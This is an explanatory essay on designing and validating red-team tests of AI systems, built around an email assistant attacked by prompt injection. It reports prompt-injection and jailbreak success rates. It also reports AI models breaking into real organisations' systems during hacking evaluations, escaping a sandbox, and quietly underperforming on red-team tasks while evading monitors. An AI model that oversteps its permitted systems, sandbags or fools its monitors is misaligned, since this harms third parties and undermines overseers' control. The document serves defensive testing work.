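Human testers generally know not to attack a stranger's computer. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it couldn't rely on its own models to avoid this in tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published that July, describes models that had broken into the systems of three real organisations. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident.

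In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. It wasn't told which systems it was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used a password from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying it as real.

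In July, Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Its September assessment is more critical. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had pursued their task recklessly.

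Anthropic then built a simulated test in which the only solution was outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models might act differently outside a simulation, but 30% is far too high to rely on an instruction alone.

An attacker that ignores its limits also spoils the test. Suppose an automated attacker gets past the email assistant by breaking into a real supplier's mailbox. This harms a stranger and uses a method that isn't in the criminal group's profile. The group would stop if arrest seemed likely, but a program won't stop for that reason unless the testers build a stopping rule into the test.

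The testers should list the permitted systems in the attacker's instructions and enforce the list with software. The attacker should be able to send email only to test mailboxes, and its account should stop working after 2,000 queries. Someone should watch the test and be able to halt it. Cutting off the internet is sensible but may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

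Some tests need internet access to be realistic. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For the email assistant, a copy of the mailbox and an invented supplier would give most of the realism without this risk.

### Choosing by the question

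A good rule is to ask which feature of the attacker could change the answer, and choose the candidate that matches the real adversary best on that feature:

- **Can anyone break the assistant?** Skill matters most, so the company should use the strongest automated attacker it can get, along with prize competitors, and give them generous access.
- **Would this criminal group make a profit?** The answer depends on the group's methods and limits. The best choice is people who understand payment fraud, with the criminals' AI tools and no more than their time, money and queries.
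- **Would the security staff notice?** This calls for professionals who can work quietly on the live system for weeks. Competitors who lose nothing by failing are a poor choice.
- **Would a model help a novice do harm?** The participants should be novices, with experts to judge whether the results would work.
- **Has an old weakness come back?** Recorded attacks are ideal, because they are cheap and identical each time.

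Most companies will have more than one of these questions, which is one reason to combine candidates. Another is that different attackers miss different flaws. GPT-Red can keep testing small variations of an email, while a fraud investigator might notice that the clerk approves invoices in a hurry on Friday afternoons. If the two work separately at first, the overlap between their findings can also help estimate how many flaws both missed.

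Combining them can also cost less than paying three professionals for eight weeks. The company could hire a fraud investigator for a week to choose the supplier, the story and the timing. An automated attacker could then use the 2,000 queries to refine the email in a day or two, and a security professional could deliver it at the pace the criminals would use.

The combined team may be more skilled than the criminal group, so the testers should record who contributed what. If the attack works only because of an idea the criminals probably wouldn't have had, the company should fix the flaw but not count that success when estimating the group's profits.

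## Giving the attacker room to adapt

The company has chosen a fraud investigator, an automated attacker and a security professional to stand in for the criminal group. It also has to decide what they may do when their first email fails. A criminal might send it again, rewrite it, try another company or go back to forging invoices. Each option gives the group another chance to get paid, so a test that stops at the first failure will usually make the assistant look safer than it is.

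### Levels of adaptation

Tests differ in which responses to failure they allow.

| Level | What the attacker does after a failure | Example from the criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Nothing, because the testers chose every attack beforehand | Sends one email copied from a public list |
| Independent repeats | Tries again without using what it learned | Sends the clerk a similar email every week |
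| Revision after feedback | Changes the attack in light of the response | Rewrites the email after seeing how the assistant treats it on a trial account |
| Learning across campaigns | Applies lessons from earlier targets to later ones | Approaches the tenth company with an email that worked on the ninth |
| Switching | Chooses another target or method | Leaves the assistant alone and forges an invoice |

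A real group can combine these in any order. A lazy one might switch to invoices without ever rewriting an email.

Most published tests use a fixed attack set or a few independent repeats. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers usually reuse old prompts, or run a general-purpose search program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. CAISI points out that many test frameworks count only one attempt. AI developers' own tests now often let attackers revise their attacks, but seem to let them learn across campaigns less often. Switching is hard to test if the test covers only a model, because the attacker has nothing else to switch to.

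### The arithmetic of repetition

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

because *(1 − p)^k* is the chance that every try fails. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries.

Tries are rarely independent, mainly because some targets are easier than others. Suppose the criminals email 100 companies and 2% of first emails succeed. If every company has a 2% chance of falling to each email, the criminals will hijack about 64 companies by sending 50 emails to each. But the 2% might come from four companies that fall half the time and 96 that never do. In that case, 50 emails to each company would get the criminals only four. Variation between targets always makes the formula overestimate the attacker's success.

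Published results fit this. The table compares the formula with results from CAISI's repeated attempts and with three sets of figures for newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. Anthropic published the third set with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, using 1,130 attacks recorded in a Gray Swan contest. The tests used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

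| Target | Success on one try | Number of tries | Formula's estimate | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

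For Opus 4.5, the formula's estimate is about 5 percentage points too high at ten tries and 36 points too high at a hundred. By then the attacker has already succeeded on most of the easy cases, and the remaining ones are much harder than average.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by replacing the single *p* with a spread of probabilities across cases. When the number of tries is large, each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the share of cases in which every try has failed by roughly the same factor. Using 100 tries per jailbreak request, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

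The same reasoning can extend the Opus 4.5 results. Between 10 and 100 tries, the share of surviving cases fell from 66.4% to 37%, which is 0.56 times as many. If another tenfold increase had the same effect, about 21% would survive, so the attacker would succeed in about 79% of cases after 1,000 tries. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two measurements, but it is more believable than the formula's figure of practically 100%.

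The simple formula is sometimes nearly right. In a test of a small open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated tries were close to independent and estimated a 99.6% chance of success within ten tries. The estimate fell to 93.6% if the attacker kept resending the same prompt.

The formula would mislead the company about the email plan. Each attempt has a 4% chance of ending in a lost payment, so 24 independent attempts would have a 62% chance of at least one loss. But that 4% includes a 40% chance that the clerk enters the false account. Perhaps 40% of clerks never check and the rest always do. Writing to the same careful clerk 24 times would then achieve nothing, and the chance of at least one loss would be about 37%.

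Other kinds of dependence push the estimate up or down:

- **Learning makes the formula too low.** If the group succeeds 2% of the time for 20 tries and then finds a version that works 10% of the time, its chance over 50 tries is 97% instead of 64%.
- **Detection makes it too high.** If the company notices the emails and blocks the group after the fifth, the chance is under 10%.

Repeated attempts also create more chances for judging errors. If a program wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, 50 failed attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. A stricter automatic check gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave about 42%. For the email assistant, the check should test whether the reply contains the criminals' account number.

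A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts against an email-reading assistant failed. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.05% (the usual upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, 2,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Willison instead objects that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, which no number of failures by other people can rule out.

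### What revision adds

In CAISI's hijacking tests, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% when red teamers wrote new attacks for the particular model being tested. They developed these attacks in one simulated workplace, but the attacks also worked in three other simulations, for travel, messaging and banking. Criminals who practise on a trial account before attacking a company they have never seen are in a similar position.

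Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern across four kinds of defence: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks. One model trained to resist prompt injection fell to 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. The most resistant filter let through 71% of adaptive attacks. On a subset of cases, their search program succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants succeeded in every case. But more than 500 people took part in the contest, so the human result is a poor guide to what a small group of criminals would find.

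Newer models are harder to attack, but revising an attack still makes it much more likely to succeed. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from real websites and tried them on seven AI agents. The injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks when replayed unchanged, and on 31% to 95% when a program could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task.

The lower figures probably better predict the success of someone who plants the same text on thousands of pages and never checks what happens. A group that practises on the assistant it intends to attack will be closer to the higher ones. The attacker's goal also matters. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks changed the agent's answer in 41% of the relevant tasks but made it take a forbidden action in only 8%. Both outcomes are possible in the email plan, where the assistant could give the clerk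 a false account number or email a colleague to request the change. The company should test both and report the results separately.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) describes attacks by 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model. A payment fraud might arouse more suspicion, so these rates may be too high for the criminal group.

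Their experiment also measured learning across campaigns. The attacker faced an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and started without any known strategies. The model resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker had to start afresh on each one, but in only 5% when the attacker could save what worked and use it on later scenarios. A red team that resets its attacker before each case can therefore miss much of the danger from a group that attacks one customer after another.

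Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 gave an attack program 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The program succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. That number dropped to four when detectors screened incoming material. The program had been trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 might have done better. Anthropic calls its assumptions "deliberately permissive", since real attackers don't know the system they are attacking and each attempt could expose them.

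An attacker described as adaptive may not learn from feedback. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker that received feedback over ten turns did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn. Testers can make the same comparison with little effort. If feedback doesn't improve the attacker's results, they should report that they measured repeated attempts, not adaptation.

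### Setting the budget from the profile

The criminal group's profile already contains most of the limits the testers need. The testers should keep practice separate from delivery, because the group can fail in private on its trial accounts but takes a risk with every email it sends to the company.

| Limit | Practice | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | 2,000 queries | 24 emails, assuming three a week |
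| Time | Within the eight weeks | The same eight weeks, including two payment dates |
| Feedback | Everything an ordinary customer sees | Usually none |
| Knowledge | The product, but not its hidden filters | Public facts about the company and its suppliers |
| Reason to stop | The queries run out | Another attempt isn't worth the cost, or arrest seems likely |

The team should practise on an invented mailbox and then deliver its attacks to one it has never seen. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar limit in Google's tests. The attacker doesn't know the user's earlier conversation, so testers measure each attack on a varied set of conversations.

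Testers should choose what feedback the attacker gets as carefully as they choose its number of queries. When Kurakin and colleagues let a weaker attacker read Gemini 4 Argon's private reasoning, the attacker's success rate rose from zero to 8%. A red team standing in for criminals should see this reasoning only if the product shows it to customers. Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. Nasr and colleagues broke one defence 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. If the vendor publishes a description of its filters, criminals can read it, so the red team should have it too.

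A test with no limits would only show the company whether somebody could eventually break the assistant. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the choice of limit can change the result. In campaigns of 500 rounds, the strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so a tester who stopped at 200 would have passed them. At 36 queries a day, the criminal group would reach round 277 on its eighth day, so the failure is the relevant result for this group. More attempts don't defeat every defence, though, as a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

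The testers should report the success rate at several points, such as after 10, 50, 200 and 2,000 queries. A reader who thinks the group will give up early can then use the earlier figures. The 2,000-query limit is itself an assumption, so it is worth continuing to 4,000 and marking any success after 2,000.

### When the attacker goes elsewhere

When a defence stops an attack, the attacker may move to another target, place or method, which criminologists call displacement. An opposing force can do the same in an exercise with free play, but most AI tests end when the prompts stop working.

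A blocked attacker's nearest alternative may be another part of the same product. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks through a graphical interface eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the email assistant can also browse the web, an attacker who can't get through by email might plant the instructions on a supplier's website.

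Criminals who use prompt injection can't choose which model their victim uses, but they can target someone else. Kurakin and colleagues found that three leading open models resisted up to 150 attempts in at most 5% of scenarios, compared with 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. As the replayed contest attacks showed, attacks developed against a resistant model can also work against weaker ones. A malicious novice who wants a chatbot's help can switch models more easily, because he can download an open model himself. A developer that counts only his failed jailbreaks would record a success for its safeguards even if he later got the same help from another model.

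The criminal group can also return to plain fraud. Suppose ten such groups attack the company each year through the assistant, each with a 4% chance of taking $50,000. The expected loss is $20,000. A new filter cuts the chance to 1%, which appears to save $15,000. But if six of the groups switch to forged invoices, which have a 3% chance of taking the same amount, the expected loss is $11,000 and the filter saves only $9,000.

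The testers can record displacement by logging every point at which a defence stops the attacker. Each entry should include what the attacker knew, which options remained, what each would cost and which one the attacker chose. The fraud investigator is the best person to make that choice, using the profile's cost calculation. If the rules allow it, the team follows the new route. Otherwise, the team should record the result as "moved to forged invoices, not tested" instead of "attack failed".

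Anthropic includes part of this in a test of whether its models could help run influence campaigns. The simulated social media platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, and the testers observe whether the model finds a way to continue. The test measures how well an AI can attack, but the vendor of the email assistant could borrow the design. It could close suspicious trial accounts during the test and record whether the team opens new ones, changes its emails or leaves.

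### When a result goes out of date

The defender can adapt too. During a test, the company should either let its security staff respond as they normally would or record that it told them not to. Afterwards it will probably fix whatever the red team found, and the result will then describe an earlier version of the assistant. The Navy's stand-ins may need revalidation for similar reasons.

Several events should trigger a retest of the email assistant:

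- **The vendor changes the model.** In Anthropic's browser tests without extra safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The change can also go the wrong way, since the rate was 0.9% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for the more capable Mythos 5.
- **The vendor or the company changes what surrounds the model**, such as a filter, the assistant's instructions, or its permission to send email without asking.
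- **The company changes how it pays suppliers.** A new rule about checking bank details alters the chance of a loss even if the assistant stays the same.
- **Attackers get better tools.** Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when older Gemini models were the attackers, but only 87% when the attacker was another copy of Argon. Nobody had changed the defence.
- **The profile changes**, because of a real incident, for example, or because the vendor discovers that one group can open far more trial accounts than the company assumed.

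The company may not hear about all of these, so it should ask the vendor to announce changes, and it should also set an expiry date for the result. Three months would match its reviews of the group's tools and queries. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google has gone further than periodic retests by running adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of the model.

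A retest can start by replaying the recorded attacks from the previous test, which takes almost no effort. If one still works, the fix has failed and the testers can stop. If none works, the team needs a new budget of queries to attack the changed assistant, because the fix may block only the emails the vendor had already seen.

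## Checking the stand-in and finding what it misses

The full test of the email assistant takes eight weeks and 2,000 practice queries, so the company would be glad if someone had already done it. Suppose the assistant's vendor hired a red team before releasing the product and now offers the results to customers. The testers spent three days trying to make the assistant break any of the vendor's rules, and six of their 50 attempts worked. Before relying on these results, the company should check how closely the testers resembled the criminal group.

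### A validation report for the vendor's red team

The military validates a surrogate weapon by listing how it differs from the real one and how each difference might affect a test. A similar list for the vendor's red team fits on one page.

| Attribute | Real group | Red team | Direction of error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2,000 trial queries | 50 trial queries | Too weak | Repeat with 2,000 |
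| Time | Eight weeks, including two payment dates | Three days | Too weak | Extend the test or stage both payment dates |
| Goal | A redirected payment | Any policy violation | Success too easy | Score the recorded attempts again |
| Follow-up | Phone calls to the clerk | None | Too weak | Have the fraud investigator make the calls |
| Knowledge | The product, but not its hidden filters | A full description of the filters | Too strong | Check whether each success depended on it |
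| Route | Emails from outside the company | Emails from outside the company | None found | Accept |

The phone calls are a new entry in the group's profile. Someone who sends a false invoice may call the clerk to hurry the payment, but the company has no evidence that this group does, so it should label the entry as an assumption.

The vendor's 12% success rate overstates the threat in one way and understates it in another, and the company can't assume that these errors cancel out. The rate includes attempts that only made the assistant write something rude, which wouldn't earn a criminal any money. But a group with 2,000 queries could develop a much better email than the testers did with 50. The company therefore can't use the 12% to calculate the group's chance of redirecting a payment.

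The company can still learn something by rescoring the 50 recordings. Suppose none of the six successes produced a false account number. Zero successes in 50 attempts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 6%, using the rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent, criminals who made 36 queries a day would have about an 89% chance of finding a working email on the first day.

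The testers should also repeat the six successes, because a success rate from one session may not be reproducible, as Srivastava and colleagues warn. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) of the security firm SpecterOps also advises testers to log every input and output and retry each attack several times.

On this evidence, the company should reject the vendor's test as support for its claim about profit. The six successes still show that the assistant can break its rules, and the vendor should fix whatever caused them.

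A company that doesn't know which rows to include can start from the questions in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which cover the time before, during and after a test. They include what biases or blind spots the team's make-up might create, what incentives the testers have, and whether the testers' resources match the adversary's. The company should add a question about which way a mismatch would push the result, because the list lacks one.

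### Who should sign it

Three people should sign the report, each for the part they know best. The red team's leader can confirm what the testers did, and whoever wrote the criminal group's profile can confirm the description of the group. Someone who will be affected by the result, such as the company's finance director, should sign for the decisions.

The red team's employer shouldn't be the only one to sign off on how closely the team matches real adversaries. A vendor that employs its own testers wants to sell the product, and a contractor wants to be hired again, so both have a reason to describe the match as close. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, goes further and defines the practice as third-party evaluation, which would exclude a developer's in-house team.

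Feffer and colleagues studied six publicly reported exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The researchers suggest that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while an outside team may recommend it but lack the power to insist. The six cases don't prove this, since the developers may have fixed every serious problem before release. But the point about power is a good reason to have the finance director sign, because she can refuse to switch the assistant on.

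Buyers can also create bad incentives. The Tech Coalition, writing about tests for child safety, warns against rewarding the companies that report the fewest failures. A vendor that makes 50 attempts will usually find fewer failures than one that makes 2,000, so a buyer who compares only failure counts would choose the vendor that tested less.

### What research papers leave out

The validation report covers only the differences its writers think of. Studies of other red teams can suggest what they may have overlooked, though counts of papers are different from evidence about what testers do.

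Sinha and colleagues cite the most detailed count, a Carnegie Mellon University review of 99 AI papers and 69 cyber papers. The AI papers left out planning and never described scanning the system, analysing it for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of these stages, but none included an attack on an AI component.

A criminal who attacks the email assistant would have to do some of the work that the AI papers leave out, such as studying the company and getting past its spam filter. But the count may exaggerate the gap in practice, because some of the teams may have done this work without reporting it. Researchers write up what is new, and journals have little reason to publish an account of a routine network scan.

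Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 papers, now mainly of historical interest. They separated harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, from harms that nearly everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaking private data. Sixty-nine papers covered only disputed harms, 19 only agreed harms, 14 both and two neither. A redirected payment is clearly an agreed harm, so fewer than a third of the papers studied anything comparable.

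Majumdar and colleagues argue, without giving a count, that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the system around it, the people who use it and how its behaviour drifts over time. They would start red teaming before development, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the product is retired. They add that most tests are in English and that most AI experts ignore insiders. For the company, an insider might be a clerk who tells the criminals exactly what the assistant reads.

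### What testers report from practice

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe what Microsoft's AI red team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. Several of its cases involve weaknesses that a narrower test would have missed:

- A program that processed videos relied on an outdated component, and an attacker could use a malicious video file to reach the company's internal systems. Testing the AI model alone would not have revealed this.
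- A model that accepted both text and images usually refused harmful requests in text but often obeyed the same requests when they appeared in an image.
- A chatbot might respond badly to someone in distress who had no wish to attack it. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as adversaries for this reason.

One of the Microsoft team's illustrations is close to the running example. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises a user's messages, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The case is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that the attack is common, but it shows that the team considers the same kind of attacker.

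The Microsoft paper is good evidence that these blind spots exist in real products. It doesn't show how often they occur, because it covers a few cases chosen to be instructive and doesn't report how many of the 80 operations found each kind of flaw.

Van Tuyl, whose firm tests companies' AI systems, reports that most of the problems he finds are familiar. Companies connect a chatbot to their email, documents and customer records, and give it far more access than it needs. An attacker who takes over the chatbot's account can use all that access. This agrees with Microsoft's experience, although a firm that specialises in access problems may find more of them because it looks for them. The email assistant's testers should at least list everything that the assistant's account can read and do.

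Time also affects what testers find. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Two of the exercises with subject experts lasted six or seven months. The vendor's testers had three days and got credit for any violation, so they had the same incentive as the crowdworkers to collect easy successes.

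These works agree, but they aren't fully independent. Feffer, Sinha and a colleague worked on both the 2024 review and the comparison of AI and cyber papers. Majumdar and colleagues cite the 2024 review and Microsoft's paper for some of their criticisms. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from four unconnected groups.

### Comparing tests with later incidents

A more direct way to find blind spots is to compare real incidents with what earlier tests covered. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies seldom publish enough about their tests. Three cases show how much an outsider can learn.

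Anthropic has published the most about the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. No outsider had attacked the models, so these cases concern the developer's checks on its models' behaviour, not a stand-in for criminals. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that the models would behave this badly. Anthropic admits it had never set a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no permitted solution.

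However, Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour. Its published safety reports describe one model that made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and another that searched a computer's running programs for passwords. Anthropic had therefore found the weakness but underestimated how severe it could become. It could not trace the behaviour to a single cause in training, and it expects its tests to have other gaps.

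Sinha and colleagues report that researchers found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model and told the company, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw. They think better coordination might have prevented this. Their account doesn't establish whether Google's testers missed the flaw or found it and accepted the risk.

In the third case, the Salesloft Drift breach, attackers did steal data. Van Tuyl writes that they got into one system, stole access tokens connected with a chatbot, and used them to reach other systems and sensitive data. (An access token lets one program act in another without a password.) The attackers didn't need to trick the chatbot, so even a perfect jailbreak test could have missed the danger. Van Tuyl doesn't report what the chatbot's owner had tested, so we can't tell whether a red team overlooked the tokens or warned about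 them in vain.

The comparison is also biased against testing. When a red team finds a flaw and the owner fixes it, no incident follows and nobody writes about it. So a collection of incidents will contain many tests that missed a flaw and few that caught one. It can show which kinds of flaw get through, but not what share of flaws the tests catch.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Two red teams that test the same system separately can estimate how many flaws neither has found. The vendor used the same method earlier to estimate how many criminal groups it had not identified.

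Suppose Team A finds 40 flaws in the email assistant, Team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A has then found 40% of Team B's flaws and, if those are typical, about 40% of the total. In general,

*estimated total = A × B / shared*

which gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

If the teams had 24 flaws in common, the estimate would fall to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. They would have found 46 of these, leaving four undiscovered. A larger overlap between the two lists therefore suggests a more complete search.

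The estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. With 12 shared flaws, chance alone could easily put the true total anywhere from about 65 to 130. Several practical mistakes can also distort it:

- **The vendor fixes Team A's flaws before Team B starts.** Team B can't find them again, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes much too high. Both teams have to test the same version.
- **The teams divide up the work.** If one team tests emails and the other tests attachments, they might share only three flaws, which would give an estimate of 400.
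- **Nobody has defined a flaw.** If the teams count every wording of an email as a new flaw, they will share almost none. If they count "prompt injection" as a single flaw, they will share it straight away. A sensible rule is to count two findings as one flaw if the same repair would fix both.

The result is also only a count of flaws, so it doesn't measure how much they could cost the company. One of the 42 missing flaws could cost more than the 58 known ones combined.

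### How similar teams create false comfort

The most dangerous error occurs when two teams think alike. Suppose the assistant really has 100 flaws, half involving the wording of emails and half involving how the company pays its suppliers. Both teams consist of AI researchers who never look at the payment process.

| | Wording | Payment process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
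| Found by Team A | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Found by Team B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Found by both | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 50 | 54 |

The formula gives 50 flaws in total, with four still to find. This is right for the flaws in wording, but the teams have missed 54 flaws in all. The company couldn't detect the problem from the two lists, because each team's results seem to confirm the other's.

Someone with a different background can expose the mistake with little work. If there were only 50 flaws and the teams had found 46, about 18 of the next 20 anyone found should already be on their lists. Suppose a fraud investigator spends a few days with the accounts department and finds 20 flaws, only five of them on the lists. The company now knows of 61 flaws, so the estimate of 50 must be wrong.

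Automated attackers can easily share a blind spot. Two teams that use the same model or collection of attack programs may produce nearly the same list even if they never meet. CSET points out that an automated framework can't help users decide which kinds of failure to look for. If both teams choose the framework's standard categories, they will overlook the same things.

An AI attacker may also try less hard than it could. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that an OpenAI model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. If both teams relied on such a model, they might find the same easy flaws and skip the same hard ones. Their lists would overlap heavily, and the formula would give a low estimate of how many flaws were left to find.

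### Recruiting different people

The obvious remedy is to recruit people who would look for different things. Two AI researchers from different countries may attack the assistant in similar ways, while a fraud investigator or a former accounts clerk would probably start somewhere else. Feffer and colleagues found that subject experts and academics chose different risks from crowdworkers and explored them in more detail. But the experts also had more time, so their expertise may not explain all the difference.

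The evidence on language is mixed. Srivastava and colleagues describe a Chinese test set that revealed weaknesses English test sets had missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested some small models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English alone carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. They don't know whether this holds for languages with less written material. If the company has suppliers who write in Vietnamese, a few days with a Vietnamese-speaking tester would show whether its own assistant's safety training carries over to that language.

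### Bringing in outsiders

Having to show records to an outsider can make a search more thorough even before the outsider begins to look, as happened when Anthropic searched for incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. While gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate, it noticed some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

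An outside team isn't necessarily independent, however. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into real systems during tests by the same firm, Irregular, which describes the breaches as a single issue. Because all four companies had hired the same firm, its fault affected all of them. Before the email assistant's owner hires a second red team, it should ask whether the team uses the same tools, test systems or subcontractors as the first.

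### Planting flaws

The company can also measure a red team by planting flaws in a copy of the system. Someone outside the team might loosen a filter, or let the assistant send email without asking the user. If the team finds six of ten planted flaws, it has probably found about 60% of the real flaws of the same kind. If it has also found 30 real flaws of that kind, there are probably about 50 in total. This is the two-team calculation again, with the planted flaws as the second team's list.

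Planted flaws are especially useful for testing an automated attacker that might be holding back. If it misses flaws that it found easily in an earlier test, its owner has reason to suspect that it is. But the method has the same weakness as using two similar teams. Planting only flaws in wording doesn't test whether the team can find flaws in the payment process, so the company should ask the fraud investigator to plant some of those. The company must remove all the planted flaws afterwards.

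Anthropic did something similar with its monitors, programs that watch a model for dangerous behaviour. It used the incidents as known cases to test what the monitors would have caught. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this behaviour reliably. Others, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to classify its actions as causing no real harm. This tested monitors, not a red team, but it revealed a specific weakness that Anthropic could work on.

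### Reviewing every incident

After a real incident, the company should find out which of four things happened: the red team never tried the attack, the team tried and failed, the team succeeded but nobody fixed the flaw, or the records are too incomplete to tell. The profile may need a new entry if nobody tried the attack, and the team may have needed more queries or skill if it tried and failed. If the team had reported the flaw, more testing won't help, and the company should ask who decided not to fix it. If the records are incomplete, the testers need to keep better ones.

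The company can compare its validation report with public reports of attacks on other people, such as Anthropic's account of scams and fraud in September 2026, without waiting for an incident of its own.

There is some evidence that reviews lead to better tests. Anthropic's checks before release now include the simulated exercise it built after its incidents, and that exercise showed that newer models still sometimes take harmful actions. But a review can also make testers concentrate on the last attack. If criminals defraud the company by telephone, it will probably test telephone calls thoroughly the following year, and the next group may write to the clerk in Vietnamese. The company should reserve part of each test for attacks it has not yet heard of anyone suffering, and let the newest member of the team choose them.

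## Turning test results into claims about real attackers

Suppose the company has corrected the mismatches in its validation report and run a new test, in which all 500 attack emails failed. The finance director wants to know whether she can switch the assistant on. To answer her, the testers have to define failure, work out how high the attacks' true success rate could still be, and check whether criminals could make money at that rate.

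### What counts as a success

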